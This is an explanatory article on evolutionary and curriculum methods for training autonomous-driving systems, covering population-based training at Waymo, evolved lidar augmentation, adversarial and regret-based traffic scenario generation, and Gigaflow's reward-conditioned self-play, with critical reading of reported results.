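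Jaderberg and colleagues got similar results on harder problems. On a set of three-dimensional game levels, a population of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search using the same number of networks. Copying only the weights, or evolving only the hyperparameters, gave smaller gains than doing both. Training with PBT's final settings throughout also gave worse results, so changing the settings during training was itself useful. Populations of ten or fewer were unreliable, and 20 to 40 networks were enough for steady improvement.

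### The pedestrian detector of 2019

*How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes the first experiments by Waymo and DeepMind. They trained a region proposal network, which draws boxes around the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists that the car's sensors detect. Recall is the share of the people present that the network finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain a person. Waymo wanted to keep recall above 99% while reducing the number of false boxes. This priority makes sense because missing a pedestrian is usually far more dangerous than braking for one who isn't there.

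PBT scored every network every 15 minutes, or 672 times in a week of training, whereas researchers normally evaluate a network only occasionally before training ends. The team spread the work over hundreds of machines in Google's data centres. They also had to make the evaluation realistic, because its scores determined which networks survived. A test of mostly clear daytime scenes, for example, could have favoured a detector that fails at night.

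The selected networks produced 24% fewer false positives than the hand-tuned equivalent and kept recall high. Chen reports that a network trained with the schedule PBT discovered outperformed Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources, though that figure may leave out the computing used to find the schedule. Chen also reports that PBT needed half the computing of a parallel random search to find better schedules.

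These results come from the companies themselves, and Waymo posted the same account on its blog, so the two publications count as one source. Chen doesn't give the absolute number of false positives, the population size or how much the results varied between runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 24% was luck. Waymo's cars also used several other networks and methods to detect the same road users, so false detections across the whole system may have fallen by much less. The experiment selected a detector and did not train a driving policy, and nobody measured whether the car drove better as a result.

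### Selecting on a measure that has no gradient

The table shows what a 24% cut could mean. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo.

| Detector | People found, out of 1,000 | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 990 | 500 | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| With 24% fewer false boxes | 990 | 380 | 99.0% | 72.3% |
| Draws boxes only when very sure | 950 | 150 | 95.0% | 86.4% |

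Gradient descent can't work directly on the last two columns. The network gives each possible box a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the box if the confidence is above a threshold, say 0.5. A tiny change to a weight might move a false box from 0.620 to 0.619. The system still keeps the box, so precision doesn't change and its slope is zero. When a confidence crosses the threshold, precision jumps, so it has no usable slope there either.

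Engineers therefore train detectors on a smooth substitute, commonly cross-entropy, which assigns a false box a loss of $-\ln(1-c)$, where $c$ is its confidence. Lowering one false box's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 reduces this loss by 1.39 but leaves the box in place, while lowering another's from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces it by only 0.04 but removes the box. Training on the loss usually improves precision in the end, but it may not when precision depends on which boxes fall just above the threshold.

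Selection requires only a count of errors, so it can keep a network with 380 false boxes over one with 500 without identifying which weights made the difference. It can also enforce the condition on recall. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a general PBT service in which fitness can be a list of scores in order of priority. If the first score were whether recall was at least 99% and the second were precision, the third detector in the table would lose to both of the others despite having the highest precision. Five of the paper's nine authors contributed to the Waymo project or advised it, but Chen doesn't say whether Waymo's fitness took this form. The paper's own test was on speech synthesis.

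PBT can only select among the candidates that gradient descent on the smooth loss produces. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the loss and the final measure should be correlated. If no setting of the loss led to a detector with few false boxes, PBT would have no good detector to select.

### Early bloomers and lucky winners

Chen reports that PBT favours networks that do well early. A network whose settings would produce better results later can lose a comparison and be eliminated before it has time to improve. For example, lowering the learning rate often raises the score at once, even when a high rate would have led to a better network in the end.

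*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) compared ordinary population-based training (PBT) with hand-tuning on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The schedule PBT found gave 71.7% accuracy, while a hand-tuned schedule gave 76.6%. The paper's own variant, which uses sub-populations and considers both how well networks perform and how fast they are improving, reached 76.5%. So PBT can do worse than careful hand-tuning, and Waymo's favourable result doesn't guarantee the same elsewhere. Researchers were still proposing new versions in 2025, including *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*.

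Waymo and DeepMind tried to keep more variety in the population. A larger population helps, since more slow starters survive by chance, but it requires more computing. The team therefore divided the population into niches, groups whose members compete only with each other, so a fast starter in one niche could not displace a slow starter in another. NEAT uses species to protect new network structures in a similar way.

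Waymo also used fitness sharing, which gives unusual networks an advantage. In a common textbook form, each candidate's score is divided by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is. Suppose three similar detectors score 72 and a very different one scores 70. If the crowding measure is 1.1 for the first three and 1.0 for the fourth, their adjusted scores are 65.5 and 70, so the unusual detector wins. Chen doesn't give Waymo's formula or say how much of the improvement came from niches or fitness sharing. Both methods use some computing power on networks that are currently weaker and may never catch up.

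PBT can also overfit to the examples used for selection. Suppose 16 detectors are equally good, but the random choice of test scenes shifts each one's measured precision by about one percentage point. The detector with the highest score will then appear about 1.8 points better than it is. PBT repeatedly selects high scorers and copies their weights, so the population can gradually adapt to the quirks of the selection scenes, even though gradient descent never trains on them.

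Waymo used three sets of examples. The networks learned from the training set and competed on the validation set, and the team then checked the final network on an evaluation set used for neither. The evaluation set gives an unbiased estimate of the final network's performance, but it doesn't stop the population from fitting the validation set. The estimate would become biased if engineers also used the evaluation set to choose between networks, for example by running PBT ten times and keeping the run that scored best on it.

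### Evolving the training data for lidar

Waymo's next published use of the idea was in data augmentation, which means changing labelled examples in ways that keep the labels valid. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is turned by a few degrees, so it can serve as a new training example. Waymo explained in *Using automated data augmentation to advance our Waymo Driver* (2020) that this is harder for lidar scans, which are clouds of points in space, because the operations that alter them have many more parameters than those for photographs. Blanking out part of a photograph may require choosing only the size of the patch, while removing points from a wedge of a lidar scan requires five choices, including the wedge's two angles and its distance from the sensor.

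In *Improving 3D Object Detection through Progressive Population Based Augmentation* (2020), Cheng, Leng and colleagues searched over eight augmentation operations with 29 parameters in total. The operations included rotating the whole scene, adding noise and pasting in vehicles or people from other scans. An earlier method, population-based augmentation (PBA), changed all the parameters at once, which made it hard to tell which change had helped. Their method, progressive population-based augmentation (PPBA), explores only a few operations at a time.

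Suppose a losing network copies a winner that has been exploring rotation and scaling, and the copy will explore scaling and noise in the next round. The copy slightly changes the winner's scaling values. The winner has not recently explored noise, so the copy starts from the best noise values of any earlier network. It keeps the winner's values for the other operations. As in PBT, it also inherits the winner's weights and continues training.

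The team used a detector called StarNet to compare three searches on KITTI, a fairly small set of labelled street scenes. The scores below are average precision for objects of moderate difficulty. Average precision summarises precision over many levels of recall.

| Search | Hours on Google's TPU chips | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 combinations | 8,000 | 74.94 | 44.71 | 59.92 |
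| PBA | 256 | 75.02 | 34.48 | 59.43 |
| PPBA | 256 | 77.65 | 44.08 | 61.99 |

PPBA used about a thirtieth as much computing as the random search and did better on cars and cyclists, but slightly worse on pedestrians. PBA's poor pedestrian score supports the decision to explore only a few operations at a time. PPBA also helped on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has about 20 times as many scenes. With PointPillars, another detector, it raised the vehicle score from 63.3 to 67.5 and the pedestrian score from 62.1 to 66.4. The data is augmented only during training, so the finished detector needs no extra computing in the car.

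The settings changed a lot during training. On KITTI, engineers had pasted extra vehicles into every scan when training a car detector. PPBA reduced the probability of pasting objects from 100% to 16%, and began pasting in some pedestrians and cyclists. Training with only the final settings gave worse results than following the whole schedule, as Jaderberg and colleagues had found for PBT on games.

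Waymo announced that PPBA made training up to ten times more data-efficient. That figure holds when the researchers keep a random tenth of the individual scans, with which PPBA scored 59.8 for vehicles, compared with 57.2 for a detector trained on all the scans without augmentation. But scans taken moments apart show mostly the same cars, so a random tenth of them still covers a wide range of scenes. When the researchers instead kept a share of whole recorded drives, PPBA needed about 30% of them to match the detector trained on the full set, which made it about 3.3 times more data-efficient.

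The baseline also used no augmentation. Randomly chosen augmentation, with no evolution, scored 58.3 for vehicles on the same tenth of the scans, above the baseline's 57.2. For pedestrians it scored 59.8, below the baseline's 62.3, while PPBA reached 64.2. The evolutionary search helped, but for vehicles most of the tenfold reduction in scans came from augmentation itself.

### Later results in driving perception

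Two papers from Waymo and Google in 2022 extended the method in different ways. In *PseudoAugment* (Leng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), the best networks at the end of each round also label lidar scans that people haven't labelled. The next round trains on a mixture of human and machine labels, including scenes that combine objects from one scan with the background of another. With human labels for a tenth of the recorded drives, this raised the vehicle score from PPBA's 50.2 to 56.7 and the pedestrian score from 58.5 to 60.3. Much of the gain may come from the extra data, because *PseudoAugment* also used the other 90% of the drives, without human labels, and PPBA did not.

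Leng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *LidarAugment*, found that a much simpler search did better. Zhaoqi Leng, the lead author of both 2022 papers, had also worked on PPBA. The team tested four approaches on one detector with the Waymo Open Dataset:

| Augmentation | Settings to search | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
| Four operations, tuned by hand | 5 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
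| PPBA | 29 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| LidarAugment | 2 | 77.1 | 77.5 |

LidarAugment has one setting for how strongly to apply all its operations and one for how often. The researchers tried a grid of values for the two. Counting only these two settings slightly understates the tuning involved, because the researchers had first tuned each of the ten operations separately to put them on a common scale. For shifting the scene sideways, for example, they considered four probabilities and six strengths, or 24 combinations.

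PPBA was limited mainly by its designers' decision to let it rotate a scene by at most 45 degrees, a common choice for KITTI. The detector did best on Waymo's data with rotations of up to 180 degrees, which the evolutionary search was not allowed to try. Well-tuned rotation with no other augmentation averaged 73.3 over vehicles and pedestrians, more than PPBA's 72.1 with all its operations.

A wider range might not have been enough, since PPBA lowered the maximum rotation during training in the 2020 experiments on Waymo's data, from 45 degrees to about 31 for StarNet and 24 for PointPillars. Cheng and colleagues inferred that weaker augmentation helps towards the end of training. The decrease could also reflect the bias towards early gains that Chen described, because easier training examples may raise the score quickly but limit later progress. The experiments used different detectors, so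 they can't show which explanation is right.

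## Can competition choose the traffic a driver trains on?

Most recorded driving is uneventful, with few near misses. In a typical scene, a car follows another down a street, waits at a light and moves off, and a policy that already does this well learns little from doing it again. Developers therefore have to decide which scenes to train on and how often to use each, a mix known as the scenario distribution. The simplest choice is to draw recorded scenes at random. A program can instead pick or alter scenes to suit the current policy, but then its designer has to decide what makes a scene worth training on.

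### Altering recorded traffic to cause a crash

Closed-loop adversarial training (CAT) takes a recorded scene and changes the path of one other car so that it is likely to hit the learner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, f)$$

where $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the traffic behaves according to $f$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of realistic behaviours. Training raises the return, while the generator looks for realistic traffic that lowers it.

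Each scene lasts nine seconds. CAT keeps the first second as recorded, and a network that has learned to predict ordinary traffic then proposes 32 possible paths for the opposing car, each with a probability $P_i$. CAT compares these with the policy's five most recent drives in the same scene and gives each path the score

$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j\, C_{ij}$$

Here $P_j$ is the weight of drive $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$ if the two paths collide at time step $k$ and zero if they never do. The opposing car follows the path with the highest score.

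Suppose the five drives have equal weights of 0.2. A late cut-in has a probability of 0.10 and hits four of them at step 30, so it scores $0.10 \times 0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.059$. A wild swerve has a probability of 0.01 and hits all five at step 10, so it scores 0.009. CAT therefore selects the cut-in.

CAT takes about three seconds per scene, which is fast enough to generate new attacks throughout training. STRIVE, an earlier generator with a similar success rate, takes about two and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on 400 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and tested them on another 100.

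| Traffic used in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in altered traffic | Share of route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The test on altered traffic favors CAT because the same generator produced both the test and CAT's training attacks. Recorded traffic is a fairer test, and there too CAT reduced crashes by about a third without slowing the driver's progress much. Training on hand-written attacks made the driver overcautious, so it crashed less but completed about ten percentage points less of the route. Even the CAT driver crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes, which is too often for a usable driver, so the results are evidence only about the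 training method.

### Why a pure adversary drifts towards impossible scenes

A generator that only minimises the driver's return can often do so most reliably by steering a car from the next lane straight into the side of the learner's car. Every action the learner could take then ends about equally badly, so all the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns nothing about avoiding the crash. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that training on such crashes pushes drivers towards excessive caution and can make training collapse. Restricting the generator to realistic traffic isn't enough, because a plausible path for the other car can still leave the learner no escape.

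Mei and colleagues tested whether a rule-based expert could get through each generated scene, and used the results to decide which of two attacks was better. They then retrained the generator on these preferences by direct preference optimization, which makes a network more likely to produce the preferred output of a pair. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained close.

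Unsolvable scenes made up only 4% of the original set, but they may be more common in training, since CAT picks the most dangerous of its 32 paths. Also, if the expert fails in a scene that a better driver could survive, the generator learns to avoid scenes that would be useful for training. The complete system, which also predicts where the current policy will fail and chooses scenes accordingly, needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines.

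*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps the game between driver and attacker zero-sum. It scores the attacker directly on the driver's objective instead of on a rule-of-thumb substitute, and reports better driving in rare situations not seen in training.

### Scoring scenes by regret

Regret is the difference between the return that the best possible policy would earn in a scene and the return that the current policy earns:

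$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

where $\theta$ describes the scene and $\pi^*_{\theta}$ is the best policy for it. An illustration with invented returns shows how this deals with impossible scenes.

| Scene | Best possible return | Current return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty straight road | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Late cut-in that leaves room to brake | 10 | −5 | 15 |
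| Car steers into the learner's side at once | −8 | −8 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the driver's return picks the unavoidable crash, while one that maximises regret picks the cut-in, because the driver could have done much better there.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a second learner to estimate the best possible return, which nobody knows in advance. Its method, PAIRED, trains a teacher network that builds environments and two policies that attempt the same tasks in them. The protagonist is the policy the researchers want, and the antagonist provides the estimate. The teacher's score is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If both fail equally, the teacher gains nothing, so it has to find tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist cannot.

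Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising the worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the rewards clearly separate success from failure. However, the proof uses the true regret, while PAIRED only estimates it by comparing two learners.

This difference mattered in CarRacing, the game for which Ha and Schmidhuber evolved a controller. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) let the teacher draw tracks by placing up to 12 control points for a closed curve. After 5 million training steps, they tested the drivers on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits, which are too complicated to draw with 12 points. PAIRED did badly, and worse than training on random tracks. Its teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even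 on easy ones.

The best method in the experiment generated tracks at random, kept those with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. One estimate of regret is the highest return the driver has achieved on a track minus the return its critic predicts, which requires no antagonist. The driver did better when it learned only from the replayed tracks, which made up half of its driving, than when it learned from every track it drove. Adding replay to PAIRED improved it, but it still did worse than training on random tracks.

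An estimate based on past returns can miss useful tracks. If a driver has never completed a difficult track, its best return there is low, so the track may look no more useful than an impossible one. Jiang and colleagues also prove their guarantee only for a state in which neither driver nor teacher can gain by changing strategy, and they do not show that training reaches that state. In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), choosing tracks only for their novelty beat regret-based replay on the same Formula 1 circuits, and combining the two did best.

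A related method applies evolution to the environments. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) makes small random edits to high-regret levels and keeps those that still give high regret. The paper used mazes and terrain for a two-legged walker, where almost any edit is easy to make. In traffic, moving a car or changing its goal can leave it in a wall or facing the wrong way, so edits need more checks.

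### Choosing among thousands of recorded scenes

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) applied prioritised replay to as many as 80,000 Waymo scenes, using self-play to control the cars. With 1,000 scenes, prioritised replay reached a 99% success rate in unseen traffic a billion steps earlier than random selection, and cut training time by 77%. A car counts as successful if it reaches its goal, even after a collision, so collisions have to be counted separately.

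One of their scores is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cars that reach their goals. It is 0.25 when half succeed, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when all or none do. Impossible scenes therefore get no priority, and this doesn't require estimating regret. Mei and colleagues instead weight each scene by $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of success. This gives impossible scenes the highest priority, so their method depends much more on removing those scenes first.

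No score was best for every size of dataset. With 80,000 scenes, favouring those with many vehicles worked as well as the best adaptive method, but this gave no advantage on smaller sets. Koprulu and colleagues also tried favouring scenes where the policy's driving differed most from the recorded human's. This made training faster than random selection did, but it did not make the driving more human-like, because the reward was still based only on goals, collisions and leaving the road.

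### *Lamarck's Driving School*: judging traffic by what it teaches

Collision risk, regret, learnability and novelty are all substitutes for what a developer wants to know, which is how well the policy will drive after training on a scene. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, measured this directly by letting different mixes of traffic compete. They describe a problem with two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning trains a policy on a given mix, and at the outer level, evolution looks for the sequence of mixes that leads to the best final driver:

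$$\max_{q_0,\dots,q_{K-1}} F(\theta_K) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, q_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the policy's weights at the start of stage $k$, $q_k$ is the mix of traffic, $U$ is a fixed amount of training and $F$ is the score in a driving test.

Even ten possible traffic mixes at each of 12 stages would give a trillion sequences. Ye and colleagues therefore search one stage at a time, keeping the mixes that produce the best drivers so far. They acknowledge that this may not find the best sequence. The search could discard a mix whose benefits appear only later. Waymo found a similar problem with population-based training, which favoured networks that did well early.

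Each candidate consists of a policy and 20 numbers that describe its traffic. They cover the layout of the road, the density and speed of vehicles, how sharply other drivers accelerate, the gaps they leave, and physical properties such as tyre friction. A generation works like this:

1. For each of ten candidates, select scenes whose average features are close to its 20 numbers. The pool contains 400 Waymo recordings, 1,510 variants with different traffic and 658 variants made with CAT.
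2. Train each candidate's policy on its scenes for 25,000 steps.
3. Test the policies on 50 other Waymo scenes and 50 from nuScenes, a separate collection of recorded drives.
4. Choose the three best candidates and one at random as parents. Create four copies, three candidates that combine the traffic settings of two parents, and three with mutated settings.

A check called GeneLock rejects or corrects settings that are physically impossible or make the driving task impossible. Crossover and mutation change only the traffic, and each new candidate inherits a parent's trained policy. The title refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

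The search ran for 12 generations, so it used $12 \times 10 \times 25{,}000 = 3.0$ million training steps, not counting the tests. After one generation, three policies that had started identical behaved differently in the same test scene. One crashed, one avoided the other car but left the road, and one slowed early and got through. The policy that crashed had trained on the densest and most abrupt traffic of the three, but a single scene can't show whether that caused the crash.

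Since such a search takes too much computation to repeat for every new driver, Ye and colleagues turned its results into a fixed schedule. They recorded the mixes that did well in each generation, grouped neighbouring generations with similar traffic into six stages, and averaged the mixes within each stage. A new policy can follow the schedule in 300,000 steps without a search.

| Steps (thousands) | Focus | Traffic |
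|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | Basic driving | Dense, with short gaps between cars |
| 25–75 | Smooth control | Gentle steering and longer gaps |
| 75–150 | Interaction | Fast, dense and changeable |
| 150–250 | Road structure | Sparse and slow, with more complex road edges |
| 250–275 | Safety margins | Slow and well spaced |
| 275–300 | Stability | Calm, with little abrupt movement |

The schedule starts with dense traffic and ends with calm traffic, whereas a conventional curriculum goes from easy to hard. The names in the middle column are Ye and colleagues' interpretation, and they say the division into six stages is not the only possible one.

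### How strong is the result?

Ye and colleagues compared the schedule with replay of the recordings, an easy-to-hard curriculum and CAT. They trained five policies with each method, giving every method the same 400 source recordings and 300,000 training steps. The final test used 100 new Waymo scenes and 83 new nuScenes scenes.

| Training | Overall score | Waymo success | Waymo collisions | nuScenes success | nuScenes collisions |
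|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 78.62 ± 1.55 | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Curriculum | 79.77 ± 1.36 | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| CAT | 80.09 ± 1.87 | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Distilled schedule | 82.71 ± 0.42 | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |
| Best evolved path | 83.98 (one run) | 82.0% | 16.0% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

The paper's headline figures are reductions in performance loss, which is 100 minus the score. Replay has a loss of 21.38, the distilled schedule 17.29 and the best evolved path 16.02. The reductions are therefore

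$$\frac{21.38-17.29}{21.38} = 19.13\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{21.38-16.02}{21.38} = 25.07\%$$

In points, the gains are 4.09 and 5.36.

The evidence is better for the distilled schedule. It leads CAT by 2.62 points, about three times the standard error that the five runs imply. On nuScenes, though, drivers trained with it collided about as often as those trained on replay, and did better mainly because they left the road less often (5.3% of drives against 9.4%).

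All five runs also used a schedule from one search with one random seed, so the results don't show whether another search would find similar stages. The experiments also didn't try the same six sets of scenes in a different order, which would show whether the order matters or only the choice of scenes.

The short training may have put CAT at a disadvantage. It had 300,000 steps here, whereas Zhang and colleagues' settings list "10E6", which literally means ten million but may be a slip for one million. The lower limit would most affect a method that improves slowly.

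The best evolved path is harder to judge because Ye and colleagues compared the winner of a search with the averages of ordinary runs. Its policy also trained for 300,000 steps, but the search used ten times as many to find it. The researchers chose the path before looking at the final test, which avoids one source of bias. If CAT's scores follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, the best of ten CAT runs would score about 83.0 on average, close to the evolved path's 83.98. That estimate somewhat favors CAT because it assumes the best run is chosen by its test score.

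The evolved path leads only because of its results on nuScenes. On the Waymo test, it succeeded less often and collided more than the distilled schedule. Half of the scenes used to select candidates came from nuScenes, so the search could favour traffic that prepares a driver for that dataset. The test used different scenes, but as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show how the driver would cope with a completely unfamiliar dataset.

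They also ran the search without some of its parts. The score fell to 71.78 when random scenes replaced the evolved mixes, and to 67.89 when each stage restarted from the initial policy. The second result is weak evidence about the value of inheritance, because the final driver had trained for only 25,000 steps instead of 300,000. Ye and colleagues call the restart test deliberately destructive and treat it as a check on the mechanism.

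Training on random scenes scored almost seven points below plain replay, which is surprising because neither method searches for scenes. Generated variants make up 84% of the pool, while the tests use recorded traffic, so random selection may have given the driver too much artificial traffic. If so, part of the search's benefit came from avoiding a problem that the pool created. However, this was a single run.

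### The fitness is a choice too

Ye and colleagues avoid guessing which traffic will be useful, but someone still had to define good driving. Their fitness function is

$$F = 40 + 0.36S_W - 0.15C_W - 0.09O_W + 0.24S_N - 0.10C_N - 0.06O_N$$

where $S$, $C$ and $O$ are the percentages of drives that succeed, collide and leave the road, and the subscripts stand for Waymo and nuScenes. Like the weights in a reward function, these numbers are the designers' choice. If 1% of Waymo drives change from success to collision, the score falls by 0.51. If those cars just stop and never arrive, it falls by 0.36, so a crash costs only about 1.4 times as much as a failure to arrive. The formula also treats a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash alike, and has no terms for comfort or traffic rules.

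Which driver comes first depends on how the datasets are weighted. With the same penalties applied to each dataset separately, the distilled schedule scores 87.7 on Waymo and 75.2 on nuScenes, while the best evolved path scores 84.9 and 82.6. Waymo counts for 60% of the total. If it counted for more than about 72%, the distilled schedule would beat the best path from the search that produced it. Different weights would probably have changed the search too, since the weights also decided which candidates survived.

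## How does self-play teach driving?

In self-play, the policy being trained also drives the traffic around it. It therefore doesn't need recorded or designed traffic, which the methods in the previous section select or alter. Go programs became very strong by playing against themselves, but driving has no single winner, so self-play offers weaker guarantees there.

Go is purely competitive, so if two copies of a program reach a point where neither could do better by changing strategy, no other opponent can beat that strategy on average either. This isn't true of traffic. Suppose two cars meet at a gap that is wide enough for one, with these invented scores:

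| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | Both lose 10 | A gains 3, B gains 2 |
| Car A waits | A gains 2, B gains 3 | Both get 0 |

When two cars reach a gap, either can go first, and each order is stable once both drivers expect it. Copies of one policy can therefore settle on a private rule, such as giving way to the car on the left, and never hit each other. A driver who learned the opposite rule could enter the gap at the same time as one of these copies. Without a rule, the only balanced strategy is for each driver to go 20% of the time, which leads to a crash in 4% of their meetings.

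*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. One remedy is to make the simulated road users more varied, so that no private rule works with all of them. In an early attempt, described in VentureBeat's *Apple researchers train AI drivers to merge lanes in a simulated environment*, Yichuan Charlie Tang's team kept adding different drivers to a "zoo" of opponents during training. Gigaflow, Apple's much larger 2025 study, gets its variety from a single network.

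### The simulated towns

Gigaflow runs 38,400 separate worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with one to 150 road users in each. It uses eight synthetic maps from CARLA with 136 km of road in total, and stretches, skews and mirrors them to make 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place on the road, facing a random direction, and gets a random destination with up to three waypoints. Merges, jams and blocked junctions arise without any scripted scenarios, because many cars with different destinations need the same roads.

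The simulator also randomizes the traffic lights. It sets the length of each light's phases independently, so crossing streams can both have green. It removes a fifth of the individual lights and a fifth of the groups of lights, and it switches off every light in a fifth of the episodes. A driver trained this way can't treat green as proof that a junction is clear. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, this helps on nuPlan, where the recorded light states are often wrong.

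Some road users are bad drivers by design. Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The network's input doesn't show which cars will do this. The aim is to train a defensive driver that stays safe without other people's cooperation, so the training data leaves out what the bad drivers did.

### What each driver sees and does

The policy makes a decision every 0.3 seconds. It receives the car's speed and position in the lane, a coarse map of the lanes within 200 metres, and a finer outline of the nearest road edges. It also receives the position, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users. It does not receive their acceleration, destination or driving style.

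The simulator doesn't calculate whether a lorry or a building would block the driver's view. It only lets the driver see 20 neighbours, a crude substitute that hides distant cars but never a nearby cyclist behind a van.

A small network encodes each neighbour separately, and the policy keeps only the highest value of each feature across all neighbours. Their order therefore doesn't matter, and a policy trained with 20 neighbours can handle 40 at test time. The policy and the critic have about three million weights each, which gives the total of six million that the paper reports. Neither network has a memory, so the policy cannot take into account what other cars did earlier, such as the car ahead braking twice for no reason.

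Its twelve actions combine four rates of change in forward acceleration (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) with three in sideways acceleration (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³). The hardest braking command takes a typical car from coasting to decelerating at 4.5 m/s² within one step.

The same network drives cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, with the size and handling of each as inputs. Using one network makes the simulation fast, because the computer can calculate every road user's next action in one batch, but it also makes the simulation less realistic. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share the same vehicle dynamics and the same way of choosing goals. A Gigaflow pedestrian is in effect a tiny car, which has to steer and cannot step sideways. The published settings also allow every road user, however small, a top speed of at least 48 km/h.

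### The reward terms

The paper's appendix defines the reward as a sum of nine terms, and the lane-keeping term has two parts. In the table, $w$ is the weight the simulator draws at random for each road user at the start of an episode.

| Term | What the driver gains or loses | Range of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gains 1 at each waypoint, and 1 at the destination if slower than 3 m/s | None, but the driver must come within 2–12 m |
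| Collision | Loses $w$ plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0–3 |
| Leaving the road | Loses $w$ | 0–3 |
| Comfort | Loses $w$ per step for each limit it exceeds: 3 m/s² forwards or backwards, 3 m/s² sideways, and 5 m/s³ of jerk | 0–0.1 |
| Lane direction | Loses points for facing against the lane, and more at higher speed | 0.00025–0.025 per second, with a second weight of 0–1 for the speed part |
| Lane centring | Loses points for straying from a preferred line, up to 0.5 m off centre | 0.00025–0.0075 per second |
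| Velocity | Gains 0.0025 per second, at most, for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Reversing | Loses $w$ per second | 0.00025–0.0075 |
| Stop line | Loses $w$ for crossing at a red light | 0–1 |
| Time | Loses 0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed |

The paper's main text lists penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", but its appendix mentions only red lights. The driver ran few stop signs in the CARLA tests, with an infraction rate of 0 to 0.03, compared with up to 0.58 for CARLA's own autopilot, so the training or the test set-up may have handled stop signs in a way the appendix doesn't describe.

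The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a goal 30 seconds away keeps 90% of its value. Waiting ten seconds for a green light lowers the value of a single remaining goal from 1 to 0.967. At an empty junction, only the roughly 3% of drivers with a stop-line weight below 0.033 would gain by running the light. If lights had lasted 60 seconds instead of being capped at ten, the threshold would have been 0.18, and far more drivers would have learned to run them. The trained policy also waits at longer lights in the tests, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute to its reactive design, which has no memory of how long it has waited.

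### Reward conditioning

The policy receives its reward weights as part of its input, a technique known as reward conditioning. It therefore learns to drive for many different rewards instead of one average reward.

Suppose entering a small gap would save a driver ten seconds, which is worth 0.033 points, but carries a 1% chance of a crash at 10 m/s. For a driver with a collision weight of 3, the crash penalty would be $3 + 0.1 \times 10 = 4$ points. The expected penalty is 0.04 points, which is more than the time saved is worth, so the driver should wait. With a collision weight of 0.2, the crash penalty would be 1.2 points and the expected penalty only 0.012, so the driver should go. PPO calculates each advantage from the driver's own reward, and the network receives the collision weight as an input, so it gradually learns to wait when the weight is 3 and go when it is 0.2.

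Other drivers can't see these weights. A car approaching the gap might be cautious or reckless, so the policy has to drive in a way that works with both. Private rules also become less useful, since some of the other drivers have little reason to follow them. After training, developers can set the weights for careful driving without retraining the network.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) supports the idea that such variety is necessary. It reports that self-play planners trained on fixed rewards did not generalise to a different kind of traffic, even after 100 billion steps, and it describes Gigaflow's reward conditioning as a highly effective solution.

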